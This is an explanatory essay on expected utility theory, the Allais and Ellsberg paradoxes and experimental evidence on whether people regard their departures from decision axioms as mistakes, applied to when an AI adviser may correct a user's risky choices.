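# Should AI Correct Human Choices Under Risk, and When Should People Follow a Model's Risky Choices?

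## Expected utility and how people depart from it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses between options with uncertain outcomes. People often break its rules, and economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether they are wrong to do so. The question now has practical importance because people ask AI systems about such choices. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) lists where to invest money among the questions people ask ChatGPT.

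A saver has $11,000, which is all her money. A relative offers her a share in a business, and she thinks that if she buys it, she is equally likely to end the year with $22,500 or $2,500. She would rather keep the $11,000. She asks a chatbot, which calculates that the share is worth $12,500 on average and advises her to buy it. May the chatbot try to correct her, and should she follow its advice? Both answers depend partly on whether she has made a mistake, and the chatbot's arithmetic doesn't show that she has.

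The $12,500 is the share's expected value: the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Expected utility is the same average taken over how much each outcome is worth to the person. If an option yields outcome x with probability p, then

EU = Σ p × u(x)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and u, the person's utility function, gives a higher number to an outcome she wants more. Suppose the saver's utility is the square root of her wealth, so that each further dollar matters a little less to her than the one before. Keeping the money gives her √11,000, or about 105. The share gives her half of √22,500 plus half of √2,500, which is 75 + 25 = 100. She should keep the money.

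A sure $10,000 would also give her a utility of 100. This is her certainty equivalent for the share, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble. It is $2,500 less than the expected value. Someone who will give up expected value for safety is risk averse, while someone who judges options by expected value alone is risk neutral. Expected utility theory permits both. Villiger lists what a rational decision requires: beliefs about the options, their possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome, and how much value each would yield. The chatbot used dollar amounts instead of the saver's own values, and so wrongly assumed that she was risk neutral.

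The St. Petersburg game shows why expected value alone is a poor standard. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite. Yet Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* that people will pay only a small sum to play, and most of the language models they tested also named a finite price. For someone with square-root utility and no other money, the game is worth about $5.83.

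### The axioms

What the theory requires is consistency. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first axiomatic form in the 1940s. The axioms, in the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), come to this:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she finds X at least as good as Z.
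- Continuity: if she ranks Y between X and Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Independence: she prefers X to Y if and only if she prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability, and Z otherwise, to the gamble that gives Y with the same probability, and Z otherwise.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, her choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. Her preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

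Most of the argument concerns the independence axiom. The idea behind it is that a part that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The statistician Leonard Savage built a similar rule, the sure-thing principle, into his theory for cases where the probabilities are not given. The same intuition supports both rules, but Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that they are not mathematically equivalent and that decision theorists treated them as the same for years.

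A choice or set of choices that breaks an axiom departs from the theory. It may or may not also be a mistake, meaning something the person would give up once she understood it. The saver's refusal doesn't depart from the theory, since many utility functions fit it. To break independence, a person has to make at least two choices that are inconsistent with each other.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous pair in 1952. He used sums of 100 and 500 million francs; later writers use dollars. A person first chooses between

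- A: $1 million for sure
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and then, separately, between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utility of nothing, of $1 million and of $5 million. Choosing A over B means

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

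and taking 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This reverses the previous inequality, so no three numbers can satisfy both, however cautious or greedy the person is. A lottery with 100 numbered tickets shows how independence applies.

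| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Someone who obeys independence therefore takes either A and C or B and D. Independence allows the cautious pair, A and C, but only a very cautious person would choose it. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $5 million has utility 1, then winning $1 million must have a utility above 10/11.

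Mongin went back to the records of the 1952 Paris conference, where Allais clashed with Savage and the American school, and found that Allais was concerned with the "rational man", as opposed to the "real man". Allais held that a prudent and perfectly rational person could choose A and D. This is a stronger claim than the one in textbooks, which usually present the problem as evidence about how people behave.

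### The Ellsberg urn

Unlike the Allais problem, Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem leaves out some of the probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or $100 if it is black? Would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow?

Most people bet on red in the first question and on black or yellow in the second. Betting on red rather than black suggests that they think red is more probable than black. Betting on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" suggests the opposite, since yellow wins either way. So no assignment of probabilities fits both bets, whatever the person's utility for money. Together, the two bets violate the sure-thing principle, because the questions differ only in what a yellow ball pays.

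The chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. In both choices, people prefer the bet with known odds. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, reserves the word "risk" for choices where the person knows the probabilities, or thinks it suitable to act as if she did. When she does not know them, she faces ambiguity. The Ellsberg bets show an aversion to ambiguity, which is not the same as an aversion to risk. Judging each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning reproduces these preferences. Red then scores 1/3 against 0 for black, and "black or yellow" scores 2/3 against 1/3 for "red or yellow". Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described such behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and thought that many reasonable people did not want to follow Savage's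 rules.

Most decisions outside a laboratory are more like the urn than the lottery tickets, because the odds are unknown. The saver's even odds were her own guess about a relative's business, and if she distrusts that guess, she has a reason for caution that no utility function for money can represent.

### Weighting, framing and noise

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered the best-known description of such behaviour, prospect theory, in 1979. One part of it is probability weighting: people act as if they had distorted the probabilities, giving small ones too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight of a probability p is

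w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ)

where σ = 1 means no distortion. With σ = 0.7, a 1% chance counts for nearly 4%, and an 80% chance for about 68%.

Kahneman and Tversky tested a simpler relative of the Allais problem, now called the common ratio problem. In their experiment, 80% of people preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so an expected utility maximiser would choose the same prize both times. Under the weighting formula, going from certainty to 80% reduces the weight by about a third, while going from 25% to 20% reduces it by only about an eighth. The gamble on 4,000 is therefore relatively more attractive when neither option is certain.

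The other part is framing. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks to avoid losses. Someone who is given $1,000 and then offered either a further $500 or a coin flip for a further $1,000 will probably take the $500. If she is instead given $2,000 and must either lose $500 or flip a coin to decide whether she loses $1,000, she will probably flip the coin. Both choices are between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. A chatbot can likewise describe the business share as ending up with $22,500 or $2,500, or as gaining $11,500 or losing $8,500, and the saver's answer may depend on which description it uses.

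Researchers have not settled how common these departures are. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments and called the Allais pattern fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and it tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the best and the worst outcome. Hypothetical payoffs do not fully explain the pattern, though. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, found more departures when they raised the incentives in an Allais experiment.

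Random mistakes can look like departures from expected utility. Suppose people truly prefer the sure 3,000 but sometimes pick the wrong option by accident. Dividing all the chances by four also divides the gap in expected utility between the options by four, so the same carelessness flips more choices, and people with consistent preferences seem to drift toward the long shot. McGranaghan and colleagues raised this worry in 2024, asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations have their own biases. They propose counting only the cases where the majority switches sides, since under a wide range of models random error can shrink a majority but cannot overturn it. By that test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments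 show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who always weights probabilities by the formula above, with σ = 0.8, and gave her 3,645 pairs of choices. Her answers conflicted with expected utility in only 383 pairs, and in all of those the sure sum was within about a fifth of the gamble's expected value. So a person may have a lasting tendency to depart from expected utility but seldom show it. An adviser may have only a single inconsistent pair of answers as evidence, and that could equally be a slip.

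### Why obey the axioms?

The best-known defence of the axioms is that people who break them can be exploited. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is better. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it carries more prestige for slightly less pay, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. A dean who charges $20 a swap can move her from full to assistant to associate and back to full professor, leaving her with her original contract and $60 less. If she sees this coming she can refuse a swap, so Gustafsson changes the scheme to work on people with foresight. The dean first offers to let her keep her contract for a small fee. If she declines,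 he will offer the associate post, and if she declines that, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post if it were offered, so she would accept the associate post first, because she prefers it. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate post even after the fee, so she pays to keep a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

That argument is aimed at circular preferences, which few people defend. The case against the Allais choices rests on dominance, the principle that nobody should take an option that is worse than another whatever happens. Suppose a woman who prefers A to B and D to C holds a ticket that will give her C if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the flip she will pay a dollar to exchange C for D, or B for A. Yet her original ticket gave her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and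 a 45% chance of nothing, and with the exchanges she has the same chances, less a dollar. Foreseeing this, she will pay fifty cents before the flip to remove the option of exchanging, and so end up worse off in every case than if she had kept her ticket and made no exchange. Gustafsson runs the same argument against the Ellsberg bets. It depends on the premise that at each point a rational person considers only what she can still reach, which he calls decision-tree separability. Someone who resolved before the flip to make no exchange, and kept to it, would lose nothing. Gustafsson rejects this reply, but it is the best one available to a defender of the Allais choices.

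### Why break them?

One defence of the Allais choices is based on regret. Someone who gets nothing from B has given up a certain million, unlike someone who gets nothing from D. If these count as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. For example, if nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 0.9 and $5 million has 1, then D beats C by 0.100 to 0.099, and A beats B as long as nothing-with-regret has a utility below −0.1. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives a general version of this argument, in which the Allais choices satisfy independence once an outcome includes what would have happened under the other choice. But redescribing outcomes can make almost any set of choices consistent. Even the academic with the circular preferences could argue that a contract she has paid to keep is different from the one she started with. A defender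 of regret needs a rule for which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

Allais thought it reasonable to accept a lower expected payoff in exchange for certainty. Choosing A guarantees a person the million, whereas she will probably get nothing from either C or D, so she may as well try for the larger prize. He proposed that people value a gamble at its expected utility plus a term for how spread out and lopsided its possible results are. Expected utility theory can explain some of certainty's appeal, because a person who knows she will have the million can sign for a house today, which makes the outcome itself better. But Allais held that the spread of a gamble also matters in itself, and that no average of utilities can capture this, however carefully one describes the outcomes.

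The philosopher Lara Buchak has given the most developed theory of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to give them the same curved utility function. Buchak gives the latter a straight one, together with a risk function r that sets how much weight good results get when they come about only some of the time. With the outcomes ranked from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ),

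REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of xᵢ or better) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

where i runs from 2 to n. If r(p) = p this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², and utility is the square root of the prize in millions, then A scores 1 against 0.992 for B, while D scores 0.022 against 0.012 for C. Those are the Allais answers, from a person who applies one fixed rule throughout.

A theorem Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 gives another reason to separate the two kinds of caution. If an expected utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Many people might refuse the small bet, but hardly any of them would refuse the large one no matter how much they could win, so the curve of their utility cannot explain their caution. But critics of Buchak's theory object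 that people who follow it will sometimes turn down free information, and will sometimes make plans they later want to drop, which is the weakness the coin-flip argument exploits.

Either kind of caution could explain the saver's refusal. If each dollar matters as much to her as the last but her risk function is p², she values the business share at $2,500 + ¼ × $20,000 = $7,500 and again keeps her $11,000. A chatbot cannot infer from her refusal alone which kind of caution she has. With the same square-root utility, though, the orthodox saver would choose B over A, while the one who also weights by p² would choose A.

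## Whether people regard their own departures as mistakes

When Allais put a version of the problem to Savage in 1952, Savage chose the equivalents of A and D, which violated the sure-thing principle of his own theory. He later rewrote the choices as a lottery with numbered tickets, switched from D to C, and described the switch as correcting an error. He granted that preferences are subjective and in an important sense cannot be wrong, but said that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

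Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define a mistake in this subtle sense as a departure from an axiom that the person would not maintain once she understood the full implications of the axiom and of her own choices. A departure she would maintain is intentional, even if she did not think of the axiom when she chose. The definition does not specify the cause of a mistake, which could be inattention, a random slip or a failure to see how a rule applies. Because it depends on the person's own judgment, the same pair of answers can be a mistake for Savage but not for Allais.

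In 2010, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a test in which people are told what the axiom requires and how their choices break it, and then choose again. Those who change their choices regard the original ones as irrational by their own standards, and teaching them the theory helps them. Those who persist regard their choices as rational, and the theory is the wrong standard for them. The test can mislead because a person may persist only because she did not understand the explanation, or change her choices only because she thinks the experimenter wants her to.

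Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already run an experiment of this kind in 1974. They gave 29 people choices of the Allais type, showed each person an argument for the answers they had not given, and asked again. Afterwards, the most common pattern of answers still violated Savage's sure-thing principle. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but for decades this was the main evidence that people who violate the principle do so deliberately.

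### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and paid them according to their choices. Besides transitivity and independence, they tested four other rules:

- Irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks X from X, Y and Z should also pick X when only X and Y are on offer.
- Stochastic dominance: if one gamble gives at least as good a chance as another of winning more than any given amount, and a better chance for some amount, choose it.
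- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both of them with something else should not change the choice.
- Consistency: someone who faces the same choice twice should choose the same way.

The Allais answers break branch independence in particular, since the two choices differ only in the part that both options share.

In the first stage, subjects saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles, which stood for unspecified gambles, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them. If a subject accepted transitivity and then chose X over Y and Y over Z, the rule would choose X over Z for her. If she declined the rule, she would choose between X and Z herself. People generally dislike giving up a choice, so accepting a rule is a fairly strong sign of approval. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included control rules, each the reverse of an axiom, such as one that chooses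 Z over X for a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z. On average, about 85% of subjects accepted a given axiom and about 10% accepted a given control rule, so they were not agreeing to everything.

In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the problems from earlier experiments that had produced many departures. Subjects who had accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow it than those who had declined it. The first group broke it 30% of the time and the second 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

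In the third stage, each subject saw every conflict between her choices of gambles and a rule she had accepted, with an explanation of which choice the rule required. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
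| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Control rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When subjects resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they usually changed their choices to follow the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half the violations of axioms that people wanted to follow were mistakes. The 37% of conflicts that subjects left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some subjects were probably tired, since in a version of the experiment that produced more conflicts, subjects left 33% unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at their last. Others may have wanted to follow an axiom in general but make an exception to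 it.

Subjects changed their gambles to fit some axioms much more often than others. They did so in about three in ten conflicts with stochastic dominance or independence, which together account for 290 of the 468 conflicts, and in about seven in ten conflicts with the other four axioms.

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence part of the experiment online with 500 people, who resolved 31% of their conflicts with independence by changing their gambles to fit it. They also changed their gambles to fit the reverse of independence in 31% of their conflicts with that rule. If people adjust their choices to a senseless rule as readily as to independence, the adjustment is poor evidence that they regard breaking independence as a mistake. They may just tend to go along with any rule they have accepted. The more reflective subjects were no keener on the axiom. Among those who scored below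 average on a test made up of questions with tempting wrong answers, 36% changed their gambles and 17% dropped independence, compared with 27% and 30% of those who scored above average.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) compared each axiom with its reverse in the laboratory data, correcting for the fact that some subjects and axioms had contributed many more conflicts than others. Subjects revised toward the axiom significantly more often than toward its reverse only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The researchers then tested irrelevant alternatives on 451 new people online and again found a difference, though a smaller one. People who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their departures on average, compared with 7% for the reverse rule. About half of the online subjects had accepted the reverse rule, which suggests that many were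 not reading closely.

The lack of a difference between an axiom and its reverse means little when few people accepted the reverse rule. For the consistency axiom, Bayle and colleagues had only seven conflicts with the reverse rule for comparison, and subjects corrected 79% of their departures from the axiom. The lack of a difference for the independence axiom deserves more weight, because the online experiment produced 471 conflicts with that axiom and 216 with its reverse.

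Bayle and colleagues suggest that some axioms are harder to understand than others. Independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance all involve mixing gambles, and people may not see that they have broken such a rule even with the explanation in front of them. But Bayle and colleagues also interpret the persistent departures from independence as a rejection of the axiom. These explanations differ, because people who don't understand an axiom haven't rejected it, and nobody yet knows whether they would if they understood it.

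### Arguments for both sides

In an experiment at the University of Osnabrück, which Bayle and colleagues count as a replication of Slovic and Tversky, 147 volunteers made a pair of Allais-type choices for real money, with the options laid out as lottery tickets. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Unlike a diagram of coloured circles, Allais's argument gave people a reason to break the principle. Everyone then chose again.

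The share of subjects who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument. At first the departures were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 subjects showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the reverse.

Allais's and Savage's arguments were about equally persuasive. Allais's argument moved 31 of its 87 readers (36%) from obeying the principle to the Allais pattern. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of its 60 readers, but half of those 32 had started with the reverse pattern, which nobody defends. The other 16 made up somewhere between 38% and 48% of the readers who had given the Allais answers. The experimenters judged Allais's argument the more persuasive because 31 people moved to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way, but more than twice as many people were in a position to move toward that pattern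 as away from it.

Even so, this makes it hard to treat the Allais pattern as a mistake in general. If a person's choice after reading a good argument for A and C shows what she thinks on reflection, so does her choice after reading a good argument for A and D.

### Choice assistants

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, kept Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but called the rules "choice assistants" and left out the control rules. They displayed the gambles so that subjects could see what each would pay on the same draw. In the last stage, every subject reviewed together all her choices related to an axiom, whether or not she had broken the axiom. They tested transitivity, stochastic dominance, branch independence and a stronger form of consistency, which requires a person to treat two gambles alike if they offer the same prizes with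 the same chances.

The 237 subjects, at a laboratory in Bonn, were less willing to accept the axioms than the students in Ohio. On average, 61% accepted a given axiom, with acceptance ranging from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues count a departure as a mistake if the subject finally accepted the axiom and changed her gambles to fit it, and as intentional if she finally declined the axiom and still broke it. They set the mixed cases aside, and about 70% of the departures they could classify were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for stochastic dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence, the rule that the Allais answers break.

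These figures probably include some people who never rejected the rule they broke. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that, in their own design, a subject may agree with a rule but decline it because she expects to follow it unaided. If a subject in Herweg and colleagues' study does the same, then breaks the rule and leaves her answers unchanged, perhaps out of boredom, they count her departure as intentional. In 29% of the intentional cases, the subject had accepted the assistant and later dropped it, which is a much clearer sign that she considered the rule and decided against it.

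### Why the results differ

Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only among people who had accepted an axiom. This excludes people who rejected the axiom and then broke it, who are the most likely to have done so intentionally. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, to 13% for stochastic dominance, 43% for transitivity, 45% for consistency and 63% for branch independence. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but an adviser who sees only a person's choices does not know whether that person would have accepted the axiom, so the figures that include everyone better match the adviser's position.

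The presentation may also have mattered. An axiom looks sensible next to a rule that reverses people's preferences, which could help explain why 82% accepted branch independence in Ohio but 40% did in Bonn. Nielsen and Rehbeck told subjects that their choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, and went through the conflicts one at a time, whereas Herweg and colleagues told subjects only what the assistant would have chosen. Because Herweg and colleagues changed all these features at once, we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed.

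The two teams also meant different things by consistency. One meant giving the same answer to an identical question, and hardly anyone would defend doing otherwise. The other meant treating two gambles alike when they have the same prizes and chances, even if they pay out on different draws. A person who cares about what she would have won with the other option has a reason to treat such gambles differently.

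The results on stochastic dominance conflict mainly because the studies presented the gambles differently. In one of the Bonn problems, shown below, a random number decides which column pays.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 38% chance of paying nothing and the second has a 42% chance, so the first is better. But someone who looks at the last column will notice that the first gamble could leave her with nothing when the second would have paid €30, and she may choose the second to avoid that regret. In two problems of this kind, 52% of subjects chose the worse gamble at least once. Herweg and colleagues then showed the same gambles to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes with their total chances, and none of them chose the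 worse one.

Nielsen and Rehbeck had also used plain lists, yet 85% of the subjects who had accepted stochastic dominance broke it at least once. According to Herweg and colleagues, the gambles in that experiment probably led people to compare the lists line by line and so pick the worse gamble. Suppose one gamble has a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $20, while another has a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $18 and an 85% chance of $20. The first is better, because it gives a 95% chance of winning more than $2, against 90%, and a 90% chance of winning $20, against 85%. But the second looks better line by line, because $18 is more than $3 and the other prizes are equal.

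In both laboratories, more people accepted stochastic dominance than any other axiom, but they violated it when the display made it hard to see. This suggests that most of them did not notice the violation. If so, many of the Ohio subjects who did not change their choices probably still did not understand the problem after the explanation.

### Independence in smaller steps

If people struggle to see what independence requires, dividing it into parts may help. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) splits it into six simple rules and tests these, along with transitivity, on 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about their retirement income. In the scenario, an investor chooses at 35 between a safe plan and a risky one. If she takes the risky one, she chooses again at 50, after her investments have done well or badly. The researchers presented these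 choices in seven ways, including as a two-stage plan and as a single gamble with the overall chances worked out. Each of the six rules requires the same answer in two of the presentations.

When a student's answers differed, she saw them side by side and said whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change either answer, both or neither. About half of the comparisons were placebos, in which her answers already agreed. The 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs toward consistency, but changed fewer than 2% of the pairs that were already consistent. So being asked was not enough by itself to make them change their answers, though seeing the answers side by side may still have led them to think the answers should match.

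Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22% of those possible to 8%, and intransitive cycles from 38% to 5%. Violations of the rule that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to the single gamble with the same overall chances fell from 26% to 9%. Students broke one rule as often at the end as at the start, in 14% of possible cases. This rule requires the investor to make the same choice at 50 whether or not she gave up the safe plan to get there. Some students apparently think that what they gave up should matter, which is also the idea behind the regret defence of the Allais answers.

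Of these experiments, this one most supports the view that departures are mistakes. Together with transitivity and some background assumptions, the six rules amount to expected utility theory, so anyone who departs from the theory must break at least one of them. The students corrected most of their departures from five of the six rules. But they had no money at stake, and nobody gave them an argument for keeping a departure. They also saw only chances of 50% and 25%, so they never faced the small step from certainty to 99% that makes Allais's option A attractive.

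When students gave a reason for revising an inconsistent pair of choices, 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as acceptance of the rule, but a person whose wants have changed may not have been wrong before. The students' choices in the two sessions also agreed only a little more often after revision (72%) than before it (68%).

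### When the odds are unknown

All of these experiments gave people the odds. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) instead studied ambiguity, using a two-urn version of the Ellsberg problem. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Students could win $10 by betting on white, green or yellow. No assignment of probabilities justifies a bet on white, because green or yellow must have at least a 50% chance and white has only 49%.

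The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an argument against such bets in 1961. If you flip a coin to choose between green and yellow, your chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. Kuzmics and colleagues offered some of the students this coin flip as a fourth bet. Some of the students who were offered the coin flip, and some who weren't, watched two short videos before choosing. One explained Raiffa's argument, and the other explained that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed.

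When the coin flip was on offer, 37% of students bet on white without the videos and 23% did so after watching both. When it was not on offer, 45% bet on white without the videos and 58% did so after watching both. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. The difference between 23% and 58% is significant, but the researchers only thought of testing it after seeing the data.

When the coin flip is available, betting on white means accepting a 49% chance instead of a 50% chance, which ordinary theories of ambiguity aversion rule out. Without the coin flip, someone who dislikes unknown odds can reasonably prefer white. So understanding the problem better seems to make people less likely to choose a plainly inferior bet without reducing their dislike of ambiguity. This is weaker evidence about mistakes than the revision experiments, because each of the 364 students chose only once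 and Kuzmics and colleagues never saw anyone change their mind.

### What an adviser may presume

A system needs stronger evidence that a departure is a mistake if it will overrule the person than if it will only point out a possible inconsistency, since the person can disagree when it is pointed out. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) argue for a high standard of proof when the aim is to overrule people's choices. They treat calling a good choice bad as a worse error than missing a bad one.

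A system can most safely presume an error when a person gives two different answers to the same question, though it cannot determine which answer was the slip. It may also presume an error when someone treats a two-stage gamble differently from a single gamble with the same overall chances, since the Cornell students corrected most such differences.

If someone chooses a stochastically dominated option, a system may treat the choice as an oversight by default and can check by showing her the total chance of each outcome. If she still prefers the option because of what she would miss by choosing the alternative, her departure is intentional.

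The presumption of a mistake is reasonable but weaker for intransitive cycles and irrelevant alternatives. Participants in Ohio and at Cornell corrected most of their cycles. But in Bonn, where the gambles gave participants a reason to fear regret, 43% of the classifiable departures from transitivity were intentional, even among people who had accepted the rule. A system that finds a cycle should therefore ask the person to rank the options, and let her decline, before it ranks them itself.

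A system should not assume that departures from independence or branch independence are mistakes. People revise their choices toward independence no more readily than toward its reverse, and arguments for the Allais answers persuade about as many people as arguments against them. In Bonn, most of the departures from branch independence that could be classified were intentional. The Cornell results show that some people would correct themselves if someone took them through the steps, but a system can't identify those people from a pair of answers.

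Bernheim and colleagues also reached no general verdict when they looked for signs of error in the common ratio effect, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They found no sign of error when they checked whether people had misunderstood the options. But the same pattern appeared in similar-looking tasks that involve no risk and have a correct answer, which suggested that the effect was an error. People's reported confidence instead pointed to error in the choices that did not show the effect. Some subjects had mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. When Bernheim and colleagues allowed for this, the pattern became much weaker in the riskless tasks and remained strong in the real gambles. That removes most of the evidence that the effect is an error. It does not prove that the effect is a considered preference, since the check for misunderstanding also missed many objectively wrong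 choices in the riskless tasks.

A system also cannot presume that a dislike of unknown odds is a mistake, unless the person has turned down an option that does better whatever the odds are. Risk aversion is not a departure at all, and correcting people's inconsistencies does not reliably make them less cautious. Benjamin and colleagues found that the students made slightly more risky choices as they revised, but found no systematic change in the students' estimated risk aversion. If the saver with $11,000 contradicted herself in her answers, the chatbot could point that out, but it would still have no reason to tell her to buy the share.

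## Whether there is a true preference to correct toward

Suppose someone who chose A and D in the Allais problem now agrees that she made a mistake. She can become consistent by switching from A to B or from D to C. Either change satisfies independence, so an adviser who knows that she erred still doesn't know which answer to change. Switching to B raises her expected winnings by $390,000, and switching to C lowers them by the same amount. An adviser that went by expected value would always recommend B and D, so it would push everyone who chose A and D toward more risk.

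Savage's switch from D to C went the other way. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how he asked himself a third question, whether he would exchange a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million (his version of the problem used smaller sums). He would not, so he brought his other answers into line with that one. But the axioms required only that his three answers agree. He relied on the third because he felt surer of it, and someone who felt surer of D could have kept it and switched from A to B.

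The same difficulty arises outside gambling. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The wording of the offer is a poor reason to value a mug twice as highly, but we can't tell from this which price is wrong. It is easier to identify the mistake when a household buys electricity on the more expensive of two tariffs for an identical supply. The household has almost certainly made a mistake and would clearly prefer the cheaper tariff, because the prices rank the options regardless of anyone's taste. Gambles can be ranked this way only when one dominates the other.

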